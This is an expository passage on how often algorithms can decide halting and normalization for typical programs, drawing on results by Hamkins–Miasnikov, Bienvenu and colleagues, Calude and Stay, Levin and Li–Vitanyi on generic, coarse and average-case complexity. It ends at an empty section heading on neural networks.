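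An algorithm that searches for the pattern is never wrong, and the share of programs on which it gives no answer shrinks exponentially with program size. Strong normalization of combinators is therefore undecidable but has a strongly generic algorithm. The cloning argument shows that the halting problem for Turing machines has no such algorithm, because adding unused states to a machine doesn't affect whether it halts. The argument doesn't carry over to combinators, because a combinator is strongly normalizing only if all of its parts are, and random padding would almost always contain a part that runs forever.

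The two theorems are compatible, even though a compiler can translate each language into the other and preserve strong normalization, because translation changes the size of programs. The usual translation from combinators into lambda terms lengthens them by at most a constant factor, but the resulting terms have density zero among lambda terms. Translating a lambda term of size n into combinators can produce a term of size on the order of 3ⁿ, because imitating variables with combinators takes many symbols. David and colleagues ask what happens under other measures of size, especially those that count variables, and whether any measure gives a density strictly between zero and one.

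David and colleagues also consider what the lambda result means for testing, since programmers test functional programs on random inputs. Random terms are convenient because they terminate, but they contain no group of more than two functions side by side. David and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as a negative result, because natural programs do contain such groups.

### Re-encoding a problem to any density

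Combinators and lambda terms are both standard languages, but if we may choose the encoding freely, we can obtain any density we like. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that for every set of numbers and any density we choose, there is an equally hard-to-decide set with that density, and also one with no density at all. For example, let B contain every multiple of 3, together with the number 2ᵏ whenever program k halts. B has density 1/3, because the powers of two, which encode all the information about halting, have density zero. Replacing the multiples of 3 with other filler numbers gives other densities.

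Ordinary conventions can affect which programs are typical without anyone intending it. In the C++-like language that Hamkins and Miasnikov mention, almost every program is trivial only because texts that fail to compile count as programs. Excluding those texts would make no difference for most purposes, but the typical program would then depend on the texts that do compile.

Jockusch and Schupp show that a problem's difficulty determines little about its typical instances. They group problems by Turing degree, where two problems have the same degree if an algorithm for either could be turned into an algorithm for the other. Every degree contains a set that a linear-time algorithm decides on a strongly generic set of inputs, for the same reason that B is easy. They also show that every degree of undecidable problems contains a set with neither a generic nor a coarse algorithm.

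We can build such a set by spreading each answer over a block of numbers. Take an undecidable set A, and for each k put all the numbers from k! to (k + 1)! − 1 into the new set if k belongs to A, and none of them otherwise. Each block is k times as long as everything before it. An algorithm that errs only on a set of density zero must therefore get most of every late block right, so its majority answer within the block shows whether k belongs to A. A generic algorithm must answer somewhere in every late block, and one answer is enough because it is never wrong. Either algorithm would make A decidable.

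The length of the blocks matters for coarse algorithms. No generic algorithm exists for the version of the halting problem described earlier, in which program 0 takes up half of all numbers, program 1 a quarter, and so on. Jockusch and Schupp's results imply that this version does have a coarse algorithm. Given a number m that belongs to program k, it runs program k for m steps and answers "yes" if the program has halted by then, and "no" otherwise. If program k halts after a million steps, the algorithm is wrong only for the numbers below a million in that group. Each group contains finitely many errors, and the groups for large k together make up a small fraction of all numbers, so the errors have density zero. People often run a program under a time limit in the same way and guess that it never halts if it hasn't halted by then. The method works here because each program comes up repeatedly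 with longer and longer limits. The result is of little use to someone who needs to know now whether one program halts, because no algorithm can compute a sufficient time limit for every program.

A time limit can also stop a generic algorithm from working. *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013), which extends earlier work of Jockusch and Schupp, proves that there is a set of density one that a program can list but that has no decidable subset of nonzero density. Such a set has a generic algorithm, which waits for the input to appear on the list and then answers "yes". If we impose any time limit that we can calculate from the input, the numbers answered in time form a decidable subset, so they cannot have nonzero density.

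For some undecidable sets, a never-wrong algorithm can answer only a negligible share of inputs. One is the set described earlier that has density zero but contains a member of every infinite list that a program can produce. On this set, such an algorithm can answer "no" for only finitely many inputs and "yes" only for members. In *Generic amplification of recursively enumerable sets*, Rybalov proves that cloning cannot produce sets of this kind from any undecidable set. The clones of an instance whose answer is "no" would form an infinite list of such instances, which no program can produce for a set of this kind.

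## Programming languages in which no algorithm handles almost all programs

Universal languages, which can run the programs of every other language, can differ in which programs are typical. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, number the programs of a language 1, 2, 3 and so on. They call its halting problem almost decidable if an algorithm decides halting on some decidable set of programs with density one. Hamkins and Miasnikov's set B is such a set. In some universal languages the halting programs have density one, and in others they have density zero. Both kinds include languages whose halting problem is almost decidable and languages whose halting problem is not.

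In one language with an almost decidable halting problem, program number y² does what program y does in an existing universal language, and every other program halts at once. Changing only those other programs gives a language whose halting problem is not almost decidable. Each of them now halts exactly when its number is in a set like the one described earlier, which has density one but no decidable subset of density one.

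Such languages waste space. In the language of squares, for example, a program's number has about twice as many binary digits as in the old language. If we rule out this kind of waste, we lose much of the freedom in choosing a language, and we can then prove that no algorithm handles almost all programs.

### Optimal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

Here, a machine is an interpreter for a language whose programs are bit strings. A program takes no separate input, and it either halts and outputs a bit string or runs forever. A program's size is its length in bits.

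A machine U is optimal if, for every machine V, there is a constant c such that whenever V outputs a string from a program of m bits, U outputs the same string from some program of at most m + c bits. The constant may depend on V but not on the string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed optimal machine. Switching to another optimal machine changes it by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, and the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits of the program. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has complexity close to a million. It cannot be much higher, because in one possible language every program prints itself, and the shortest program on an optimal machine is at most a constant number of bits longer than in that language. It is rarely much lower, because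 there are fewer than 2^(n−d) programs shorter than n − d bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^d can have such a program. With d = 20, fewer than one record in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

An optimal machine is easy to build from a universal language in which a program p can read an input x. The machine's input is p with every bit doubled, then 01, then x, and the machine runs p on x. If p is 101, for example, its doubled form is 110011. The machine reads the bits in pairs until it reaches 01, a pair that doubling never produces. If p is a 1,000-bit interpreter for some language V, the doubled bits and the 01 add 2,002 bits to a V program of any length.

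This machine is also effectively optimal, which is a stronger property than optimality. For every V, an algorithm can translate each V program into a U program that behaves identically, including running forever when the V program does, and is at most a constant longer. Here the translation only puts the header in front. Plain optimality requires that short programs exist for each output, but not that an algorithm can find them by translating V programs.

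Bienvenu and colleagues give an example of a machine that is optimal but not effectively optimal. Whenever an n-bit program halts on some optimal machine, they assign its output to the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, that has no output yet. Each output keeps a program of the same length, so the new machine is still optimal. Its halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. The string that receives an output depends on how many other programs of that length have already halted. They prove that no machine with this ordering is effectively optimal.

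### The share of programs on which every algorithm fails

An algorithm fails on a program if it gives a wrong answer or no answer. Its failure share at size n is the fraction of programs of at most n bits on which it fails. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the following for every optimal machine:

- For each algorithm there is a positive number that its failure share exceeds at all large sizes.
- There is also a single positive number that the failure share of every algorithm exceeds at infinitely many sizes.
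- For any positive number, however small, some algorithm has a failure share below it at infinitely many sizes.
- If we allow only algorithms that are never wrong, the previous statement holds on some optimal machines and is false on all effectively optimal ones.

The first statement implies that the halting problem of an optimal machine has neither a generic nor a coarse algorithm. It also rules out an algorithm that gives no answer for some programs and a wrong answer for others, if these programs together have density zero. Nancy Lynch in 1974, Schindelhauer and Jakoby in 1999, and Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler in 2005 had already proved results of this kind under more restrictive conditions on the language. Bienvenu and colleagues derive them from Kolmogorov complexity with a short counting argument.

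Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could decide which programs of at most n bits halt by running them all in parallel until H of them had halted, since the rest never will. H is less than 2^(n+1), so it has at most n + 1 binary digits. Thus n + 1 bits are enough to answer about 2^(n+1) halting questions.

H cannot be compressed by much. Suppose that some program q of n − d bits computes H from n. We can then write a new program that contains q and d and works as follows:

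1. It adds d to the length of q, which gives n.
2. It runs q to compute H.
3. It runs all programs of at most n bits until H of them have halted.
4. It prints the first string that none of them has output.

No program of n bits or fewer outputs that string, so the new program, which does output it, must be longer than n bits. Its length is about n − d + 2·log₂ d bits plus a constant, which is more than n only if d is small, so d stays below some fixed number for all n. A program that computes H therefore always needs about n bits, even if it is given n.

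Now suppose that an algorithm A fails on at most 2^(n−d) of the programs of up to n bits. We run A on all of them until at most 2^(n−d) lack an answer, then count the "halts" answers. Missing and wrong answers make this count differ from H by at most about 2·2^(n−d), so we can write the difference in about n − d bits. The difference, A and d together determine H. Since H needs about n bits, d is again bounded, and the share of programs on which A fails cannot fall below a fixed positive number.

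The description of H includes A, so the bound depends on A's length. For a 10,000-bit checker, the proof guarantees failure on only about a 2^(−10,000) share of programs, and this share shrinks as the checker gets longer. A checker's behavior could therefore be consistent with the theorem even if it never failed on a program that anyone runs.

The second statement removes the dependence on A by using sizes n whose binary digits begin with the text of A. Given such an n, describing A takes only a constant number of extra bits, so the same bound holds for every algorithm at its corresponding sizes. But if a checker cannot be shortened below 10,000 bits, these sizes have more than 10,000 binary digits, and the result concerns programs of more than 10^3,000 bits. The proof does not show that the checker fails on a noticeable share of programs at any size that fits in a computer.

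For the third statement, consider the share of programs of at most n bits that halt. As n grows, this share keeps moving, and there is a highest level to which it keeps returning. Let r be a fraction just below that level. An algorithm can find sizes at which more than a share r of the programs halt by running the programs until enough have halted. At each such size, it runs all programs until a share r has halted, then answers "halts" for those and "does not halt" for the rest. It makes few mistakes, because at large sizes the share that halts is never much above r. It uses only sizes that lie far apart, so the programs it handled at earlier sizes are a small fraction of those at the current size.

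Finding r is difficult. One of the hundred values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 gives an algorithm with a failure share of about one per cent or less at infinitely many sizes, but the proof does not show which one. If r is too high, the algorithm may wait forever, and if it is too low, the algorithm classifies many halting programs as non-halting.

How many programs a never-wrong algorithm can settle depends on the machine. If the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order, an estimate of their number settles most cases. The algorithm answers that programs well before the estimated border halt and that programs well after it do not, and it gives no answer for those in between. On an effectively optimal machine, no never-wrong algorithm can settle almost all programs. The proof uses the kind of set described earlier, which has density zero but contains a member of every infinite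 list that a program can produce. One such set consists of the strings that some program of less than half their length outputs. An algorithm can translate each string x into a program that halts exactly when x is in the set. The translations are at most a constant longer than x, and Bienvenu and colleagues show that they can all be made different, so they make up a positive share of all programs. A never-wrong algorithm answers for only a negligible part of them, because few of them halt and it can identify only finitely many that do not.

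This bound applies to every algorithm that is never wrong, at all sufficiently large sizes, and it doesn't shrink as the algorithm gets longer, but it may be tiny. On the machine with doubled headers, if testing whether a string is in the set takes a 1,000-bit program, the translations make up about one program in 10^603.

The first two statements also hold for randomised algorithms if we average the failures over the coin tosses. Bienvenu and colleagues found one exception, an algorithm that uses the same sequence of tosses for every program. With positive probability, its failure share comes arbitrarily close to zero at some sizes. The tosses determine the sizes and the time limits, and a lucky sequence contains limits that are long enough.

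The counting argument also answers the title question of *What Percentage of Programs Halt?* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) by showing that, on an optimal machine, the share of programs that halt has no limit as program size grows. A program that closely guessed this share at some large size would shorten the description of H, so any computable sequence of guesses eventually stays at least a fixed distance from the true share. If the share had a limit, a computable sequence that returned to every fraction infinitely often would keep coming close to the true share, which is a contradiction. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 must also fail, so at every large size the share of programs that halt and the share that run forever both stay above some fixed positive level.

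Calude and Desfontaines left open whether the halting problem can fail to be almost decidable for a universal function that is economical in the same sense as an optimal machine. The first statement above implies that it is not almost decidable for any such function.

### Why tables of Turing machines are not optimal

Hamkins and Miasnikov's generic algorithm would contradict the first statement if their one-way machines were an optimal language, but Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that they are not. A direct count, which is not in their paper, shows where the language is wasteful.

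A table with 1,000 states has 2,000 entries with 4,004 possible values each, so writing it down takes about 23,900 bits. Renumbering the 999 states other than state 1 doesn't change what the machine does, and there are 999!, or about 2^8,500, ways to do it. Tables of this size therefore have at most about 2^15,400 different outputs. (Machines that never use some of their states add few outputs, since smaller machines produce the same ones.) On an optimal machine, programs of up to L bits produce at least 2^(L−c) different outputs, where the loss c is constant. For tables, the loss from renumbering is about 8,500 bits at 1,000 states and about 118,000 at 10,000 states, so it is not constant.

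This count doesn't involve the tape, so tables for machines with two-way tapes are not optimal either. Theorems about optimal machines therefore don't settle Hamkins and Miasnikov's question about two-way tapes.

### Whether ordinary programming languages are optimal

On an optimal machine, a program can carry any m bits of data using m bits plus a constant. Valmari points out that a string in C++ source code cannot do this. A quotation mark would end the string, so the programmer has to write it with at least two characters. Backslashes and line breaks also need at least two characters each. If all other byte values can stand for themselves, each byte of source text carries at most about 7.983 bits of data instead of 8. This loss of about 0.2 per cent grows with the length of the text, from about 17 bits for a thousand bytes to 17,000 bits for a million, so it is not constant.

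C++ as a whole fails the test because, as mentioned earlier, almost all texts do not compile. Valmari proves this and then considers only programs that compile. The first statement would carry over if, for every program, the programs that halt on the same inputs made up a fixed share at every large size, much as clones do among normalized machines. Then every checker would fail on a positive share of programs that run on their own text. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler proved that a tiny language with eight characters has this property.

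Valmari couldn't establish whether, for every C++ program, the programs that behave the same way keep a non-vanishing share of all programs as length grows. Padding a program with an unused string produces such copies, but their share seems to shrink toward zero, because two unused strings of the same total length allow more variants than one, three allow more than two, and so on.

Some languages let a program read whatever follows it in its own file. A Perl program, for example, can read the bytes after an end marker. Valmari shows that such a language satisfies Lynch's conditions if the data can be any string and run to the end of the file. Every checker that never gives a wrong answer therefore fails to decide more than a fixed positive fraction of programs at all large enough program sizes, and that fraction is the same for every such checker.

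Another way to supply raw data is an input file. Valmari considers pairs of a C++ program and an input file on Linux, and measures a pair by its total number of bytes. He excludes programs with comments, because comments would otherwise dominate long programs. For every checker that answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know" and is never wrong, he constructs a program P that contains the checker. P reads its input file as a number x and then does the following:

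1. It runs the checker on every pair of the same total size as P and its file, and counts the answers "halts".
2. It simulates all pairs of this size in parallel until the number that have halted equals this count plus x.
3. It halts.

Suppose that x were the number of halting pairs for which the checker answers "don't know". P would then halt as soon as every halting pair of this size had halted. But P with this file would itself be a halting pair, so it would have to finish simulating itself before it halted, which is impossible. So no m-byte file can contain the right number. Since an m-byte file can contain any number below 256^m, the right number is at least 256^m, which is a fixed share of all pairs as the files get longer. If P has a million bytes, the guaranteed share is about one in 256^1,000,000, and P can't be shorter than the checker inside it.

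Valmari also considers languages in which the compiler ignores everything after the end of the program, so most long files consist of a short program followed by junk. When programs run on an empty input, for any share above zero there is a checker that fails on at most that share of programs at every size. The checker contains a table of correct answers for all programs up to a certain length and answers "don't know" for the rest. Such a table exists for every length, but no algorithm can produce all of them. When each program runs on its own text instead, it can read the junk as part of its input, and there is one positive share that every checker's failures exceed at infinitely many sizes.

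These tables make perfect checking possible up to any given length, but they cannot be small in general. Valmari shows that if a checker is never wrong and can tell whether each program of up to n characters halts on an empty input, the checker itself must have at least n − e characters, where e is a constant that depends on the language. The checker therefore has to be at least about as long as the longest programs it is guaranteed to handle.

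Typical programs on an optimal machine also differ from the software people write. On the machine with doubled headers, at each pair of bits, a random program has a one-quarter chance of ending its header and the same chance of being malformed. Fewer than one program in a thousand has a header that encodes more than ten bits, so the typical well-formed program is a tiny interpreter followed by a long string of random data. The theorems show that some of these programs are hard to decide, but programs that people write have long instructions and structured data.

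### How long to wait before giving up

Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, try to justify the common guess that a program that has run past a time limit will never stop. They show how to compute, for any k, a time T such that a program that has not halted by T will eventually halt with probability below 2^(−k). If this probability were a share of programs, we could push the failure share below any chosen number at all sizes by running each program up to the time limit for its length, which would contradict the second statement above.

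The conflict disappears because Calude and Stay choose both the program and its running time at random, and they postulate that the running time follows a computable probability distribution. For any such distribution, we can compute a time after which the remaining probability is below 2^(−k). In their main example, the probability of time i is at most a constant times 2^(−i), so waiting k steps plus a constant is enough. For an error below one in a million, this is 20 steps plus a constant, for programs of any length.

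As Valmari notes, the bound holds because the weighting gives so little weight to later times. This does not show that few programs run that long. Calude and Stay defend the premise by arguing that long times are rare under any computable distribution, so the choice of distribution matters little in the limit. But on an optimal machine, long running times among halting programs do not become rarer at any computable rate.

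The busy beaver function BB(m) is the longest time that any halting program of at most m bits runs, and it grows faster than any computable function. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if we run all programs of at most n bits, it takes about BB(k) steps until only 2^(n−k) of those that will halt are still running. The k in BB(k) is accurate to within terms of order log k and log n. After BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) programs that will halt are still running, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, this is about 10^15 programs.

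The proof of the lower bound also uses H. Suppose that after t steps only 2^(n−k) halting programs are still running. This number takes n − k bits to write down. If we know it and t, we can run all the programs for t steps, count those that have halted, and add the number still to halt to get H. Since H needs about n bits, t must contain about k bits of information. The same is true of every time later than t, so no number from t onwards has a program much shorter than k bits. But BB(k − c) is close to the largest number that such short programs can print, so t must be larger than BB(k − c).

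For a fixed share of missed programs, this lower bound does not grow with n. If k = 10, so that we accept missing up to about one program in a thousand, the bound is BB(m) for some m of at most about 10, and this value may be small. The theorem is therefore compatible with a machine on which the great majority of halting programs stop quickly, but it excludes a computable rule for reducing the missed share as far as we like.

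Calude and Stay have another result that does not need a postulated distribution. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a complexity of at most N plus a constant, whereas most large numbers have a complexity close to their number of digits. Once an N-bit program has run for a constant multiple of 2^(2N) steps, it can only halt at unusually compressible times, and the density of such times tends to zero.

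This restricts the times at which a program can stop, but it doesn't make stopping unlikely. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so their stopping times form a finite set, which has density zero even if every program halts. The new information is a computable rate at which the density falls, and it is slow. The density drops below one in a thousand only after the program has run for more than 2^5,122 steps, or about 10^1,542.

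Calude and Stay consider applying the method to mathematical conjectures. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and halt if it finds one. If it ran past the threshold without halting, that would be evidence for the conjecture. In one natural programming language, this program is 3,484 bits long. They conclude that the computation is hopeless, because the threshold grows exponentially with program length and most interesting conjectures need more than 100 bits. They also warn that the result depends on the machine. One can design a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the conjecture, which makes the threshold very small without adding any evidence.

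Later work turned the idea into an anytime algorithm, which gives an answer whenever it stops and a better one the longer it runs. It runs a program up to a threshold and, if the program has not halted, declares that it never will, with a stated probability of error. Calude and Desfontaines proved in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (2015) that thresholds based on compressible times cannot be improved significantly. *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu, 2018) therefore replaces those thresholds with a distribution built from the running times of halting programs. If program number x halts, it contributes a weight of 2^(−x) divided by its running time.

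This distribution is computable, but it puts almost all its weight on the first few programs in the list. The programs after the thirtieth together contribute less than one part in a billion, before the weights are scaled to add up to one. A small probability of error therefore reflects how soon those first programs halt, and a program that someone wants to check will usually be much further down the list. Calude and Dumitrescu also report that experiments with small Turing machines indicate much shorter stopping times than the theoretical thresholds.

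## Average-case hardness and the choice of probability distribution

The results so far measure how many programs an algorithm decides, but not how long it would take on the others. Average-case complexity theory also accounts for the time spent on hard inputs, and it applies to any probability distribution over inputs, not only one in which all inputs of a given size are equally likely.

### Generic speed and average speed

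Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on all inputs of length n except a 2^(−n/2) share, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. It is fast on a strongly generic set, but its mean running time is about n² + 2^(−n/2)·2ⁿ, or n² + 2^(n/2). At n = 100, about one input in 10¹⁵ is slow, and the mean is about 10¹⁵ steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the mean is about 13 days, although practically every run ends within ten microseconds.

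*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) uses a similar example to show that the mean running time can depend heavily on the type of computer. If a fraction 2^(−n/2) of inputs take 2^(n/2) steps each, they add about one step to the mean. But moving the algorithm to a simpler type of computer can square its running times. Those inputs then take 2ⁿ steps each, and the mean becomes exponential even though the algorithm is essentially the same. The median is too insensitive to slow inputs, since it stays low even if a third of all inputs take exponential time.

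*Average Case Complete Problems* (Levin, 1986) introduced a definition that avoids both faults. In an equivalent form, an algorithm is polynomial on average if the share of inputs on which it runs for more than T steps is at most p(n)/T^ε, for some polynomial p and positive ε. Very long runs are allowed if they are rare enough. Squaring all the running times only halves ε, so it does not affect whether an algorithm qualifies.

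The table applies the definition to four algorithms that take n² steps on all but a 2^(−n/2) fraction of inputs. They differ only in what they do on the remaining inputs.

| Time on the rare inputs | Mean time at n = 100 | Polynomial on average? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/2) steps | about 10,001 steps | yes |
| 2ⁿ steps | about 10¹⁵ steps | yes |
| 2^(n²) steps | about 10²⁹⁹⁵ steps | no |
| never stops | infinite | no |

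A generic measure does not distinguish between these algorithms. Miasnikov and Ushakov (2016) point out in *Generic case completeness* that some problems are provably hard on average but easy on most inputs. They add that undecidable problems have no average-case complexity, since a mean running time exists only if the algorithm always stops.

Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a problem is easy on average in Levin's sense exactly when it has an algorithm that is never wrong and lets the user choose the share δ of inputs of each size n on which it may answer "don't know". Its running time may grow polynomially with n and 1/δ. No such algorithm can exist for the halting problem of one-way machines. There are 20,736 two-state machines, so with δ below 1/20,736 the algorithm would have to settle all of them. The same reasoning applies at every size, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem,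 which is impossible. The Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure avoids this contradiction because the share of machines it leaves undecided at each size is fixed.

### Bounded halting

People who run software often want to know whether a program will finish within some time limit. This is decidable, because one can run the program until the limit. It becomes difficult if the program can make choices and one asks whether some sequence of choices leads to a given result.

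A nondeterministic Turing machine can have several instructions for the same state and symbol. It accepts an input if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. The bounded halting problem is to decide, given such a machine M, an input x and a limit t, whether M accepts x within t steps. The limit is written as a string of t ones, so an instance has length at least t. An algorithm can try every sequence of choices, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with t.

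Bounded halting is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the list of choices the machine makes. Bounded halting is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To reduce another NP problem to it, we take a machine M that guesses a certificate for an instance x and checks it, and ask whether M accepts x within the time that the check needs. Without the time limit, the question is undecidable. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) derives the hardness of other bounded problems from this one.

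To ask whether bounded halting is hard on average, we need a distribution over its instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan generate an instance by tossing a coin for each bit until the bits spell out a complete machine and input, then use the remaining length as the time limit. If some algorithm solves these random instances in polynomial time on average, then every NP problem has such an algorithm for every distribution whose cumulative probabilities a program can compute in polynomial time. Levin proved the first theorem of this kind for a tiling problem, where the task is to extend a row of matching tiles to a full square. Such a tiling can represent a computation, with each row recording one step.

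The simple translation from x to M, x and t does not prove the theorem, because inputs that are likely in the original problem may become very rare instances of bounded halting. For example, if a distribution gives probability one half to the string of n zeros, the translated instance has a probability of about 2^(−n), up to smaller factors. An algorithm that fails on this instance could still do well on bounded halting, but it would fail on the original problem half the time.

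The proof therefore compresses x first:

1. Place all strings of length n side by side on the line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability.
2. Write the two ends of x's stretch in binary, and keep only the leading digits on which they agree. If they agree on k digits, the stretch lies within an interval of length 2^(−k), so a string with probability 2^(−j) keeps at most j digits.
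3. Use these digits as the code for x. The ends differ in the next digit, so the stretch crosses the middle of that interval. Only one stretch can do so, and the code therefore identifies x.
4. Replace M by a machine that first decodes x and then runs M on it.

If x is less likely than 2^(−n), the code is x itself, and one extra bit records which method was used. In the example, the string of n zeros now has a code of at most two bits. In general, a string with probability p becomes an instance whose probability is at least p divided by a polynomial in n and a constant that depends on the machine. An algorithm that fails on a small share of bounded halting instances therefore fails on a small share of the original inputs.

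### One-way functions

The condition on cumulative probabilities excludes many distributions that a computer can easily produce. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) extended the theorem to every samplable distribution, meaning every distribution that a polynomial-time program can generate from random bits. The probability of x under such a distribution may be too hard to compute, so the proof guesses roughly how many bits the code should have and shortens x to that length with a random hash function. The guess is right with probability at least about 1/n. One can check any solution that comes back, so a wrong guess only wastes time, and one repeats the process until a guess succeeds.

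This extension connects bounded halting to cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Encryption and digital signatures require such functions.

If any one-way function exists, bounded halting is hard on average. Suppose instead that bounded halting is easy on average, and let y be the output of an efficiently computable function f on a random input. Whether some input with first bit 1 produces y is an NP question, since the input itself is the certificate, and the same holds for the other bits. If only one input produces y, the answers give its bits. If several do, a random hash function can single one out. The outputs of f on random inputs follow a samplable distribution, so these questions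 are easy on average too, and f is not one-way.

Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The weaker assumption that P differs from NP might not be enough to guarantee that they do. It implies that every polynomial-time algorithm for bounded halting fails on some instances, but these might be so rare that no efficient program can find them. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one standard type of proof cannot rule this out unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be equal.

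Impagliazzo and Levin also conclude that if there are no one-way functions, a program can almost always estimate the probability of the next value in a sequence that an unknown process generates in a known polynomial time. If there are one-way functions, no efficient program can distinguish some of these sequences from completely random ones.

### Comparison with the one-way tape

A simple procedure settles almost every instance of the halting problem for one-way machines, even though the problem is undecidable. Bounded halting is decidable but hard on average if one-way functions exist. The two results use different probability distributions over programs. When coin tosses determine the machine's description, each machine's share of the instances stays constant as their length grows. The same is true of a machine's clones among normalized machines, but not among ordinary random tables.

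The constant share can be extremely small, as with normalized machines. Under Bogdanov and Trevisan's encoding, a given 1,000-bit machine appears in about one instance in 10³⁰⁷, up to a constant factor. The theorem shows that if any problem in the class is hard on average, bounded halting is too, but it gives no useful estimate of how often an algorithm would fail.

The theory also has limited application to problems that people already care about. Bogdanov and Trevisan call the complete problem "somewhat artificial" and list the theory's application to natural problems with natural distributions as an open problem. For example, researchers believe that certain random logical formulas are hard to test for satisfiability, but the theory does not prove it.

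Generic measures do not make bounded halting any easier. Miasnikov and Ushakov show that if a polynomial-time algorithm solves a randomised version of it on all but a share of instances that shrinks faster than every power of 1/n, then every NP problem has such an algorithm for distributions of the kind Levin considered. Levin notes that the generic and average-case measures nearly coincide for tiling. A polynomial-time algorithm that solves all but a 1/n share of instances would yield one that is polynomial on average, because a small instance can be padded until it counts as a large one.

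### The universal distribution

Levin's theory restricts the distributions to those that a fast program can compute or sample. Without this restriction, average and worst cases can be the same, as they are under the universal distribution. It gives a string x the weight 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million zeros has a weight of about one in 400 million, up to a constant factor. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000) or less.

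The universal distribution is named for a property that Levin proved. Let P be any distribution whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Then there is a constant c such that the universal distribution gives every string at least 1/c times the probability that P gives it.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, use this property to prove that any algorithm that stops on every input has a mean running time, under the universal distribution, of the same order as its worst-case time. Their proof has three steps:

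1. For each length n, run the algorithm on all inputs of that length and find the first one that takes the longest time, T(n). A program can do this because the algorithm always stops.
2. Define a distribution P that moves the combined universal weight of all strings of length n onto this one input. A program can approximate P from below.
3. By Levin's property, the input has at least 1/c of the universal weight of its length. The mean time at length n is therefore at least T(n)/c, and it cannot be more than T(n).

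The first worst-case input of each length has a short description, which consists of the algorithm, the length and the instruction to find the slowest input. The universal distribution gives high weight to anything with a short description.

Li and Vitanyi use the example of Quicksort, a common sorting method. It takes on the order of n log n steps to sort n items in random order, but typically on the order of n² steps if the list is already sorted or nearly sorted. For a million items, n² is about 50,000 times n log n. Sorted lists are rare among random lists, but the universal distribution gives them high probability because they have short descriptions, so Quicksort's mean running time under that distribution is of order n². Li and Vitanyi remark that lists in practice are often nearly sorted, and that programmers therefore avoid the plain version.

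The theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial mean time under the universal distribution. Nobody knows whether the same is true for the distributions in Levin's theory.

The constant c limits what the theorem implies about real inputs. It grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes P, and that program must include a description of the algorithm. If the program is 1,000 bits long, c may be around 10³⁰¹. For an algorithm with worst-case time 2ⁿ, the lower bound on the mean would then be less than one step for every n below 1,000.

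Bogdanov and Trevisan prove a version for algorithms that make mistakes. If a polynomial-time algorithm for a decidable problem is wrong on at most a 1/n³ share of the universal weight at each length n, it is wrong on only finitely many inputs. If it were wrong on infinitely many, a short program could find the first input it gets wrong at some large length, and that input alone would have more weight than the limit allows. The problem has to be decidable because the program needs the correct answers to recognise an error.

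A similar argument, which is not in Li and Vitanyi's paper, applies to checkers that always stop and output "don't know" when they have no answer. At each size, a program can run the checker on every table and find the first one it leaves undecided, if there is one. By the same reasoning, that table has at least a fixed positive share of the universal weight at its size. Together with the undecidability of the halting problem, this means that the undecided share does not tend to zero for any checker of this kind that is never wrong.

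For example, the Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure fails to decide the table in which every instruction writes 0, moves right and returns to state 1, though this machine plainly runs forever. Among random tables with 10,000 states, this table has a probability of about 10^(−92,000). Under the universal distribution, it has a fixed positive share of the probability at every size, because a short program can print it. The procedure is therefore generic under the first distribution but not the second. Calling a program typical has no definite meaning without a specified distribution, so Miasnikov and Ushakov treat the distribution as part of the problem.

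### Which distribution describes real inputs

Li and Vitanyi argue that the universal distribution is a better guide to practice than the uniform one. If a computable process generates the inputs and we know nothing else about it, then with high probability the universal weight of an input is close to its true probability, up to a constant factor. They argue that simple inputs will be common and that averages over random lists may mislead.

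The argument is a better reason for caution than for treating the universal distribution as a description of real inputs. Levin's property implies that an algorithm with a low mean running time under the universal distribution also has a low mean, up to a constant factor, under every computable distribution. But a low mean under one computable distribution doesn't guarantee a low mean under the universal distribution. Quicksort, for example, is fast under the uniform distribution, which is computable, but slow under the universal one. Even when the two distributions give similar probabilities to most inputs that occur, the means can differ greatly, because a few rare inputs can dominate a mean.

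No program can compute the universal distribution exactly, so nobody can test an algorithm on samples drawn from it. Researchers have therefore studied versions that count only programs with a limited running time. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) show that under a hardness assumption, such a version is samplable and is universal among samplable distributions. Under the same assumption, they determine how slow an algorithm can be in the worst case if it runs in polynomial time on average for every samplable distribution.

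### Neural networks with random noise

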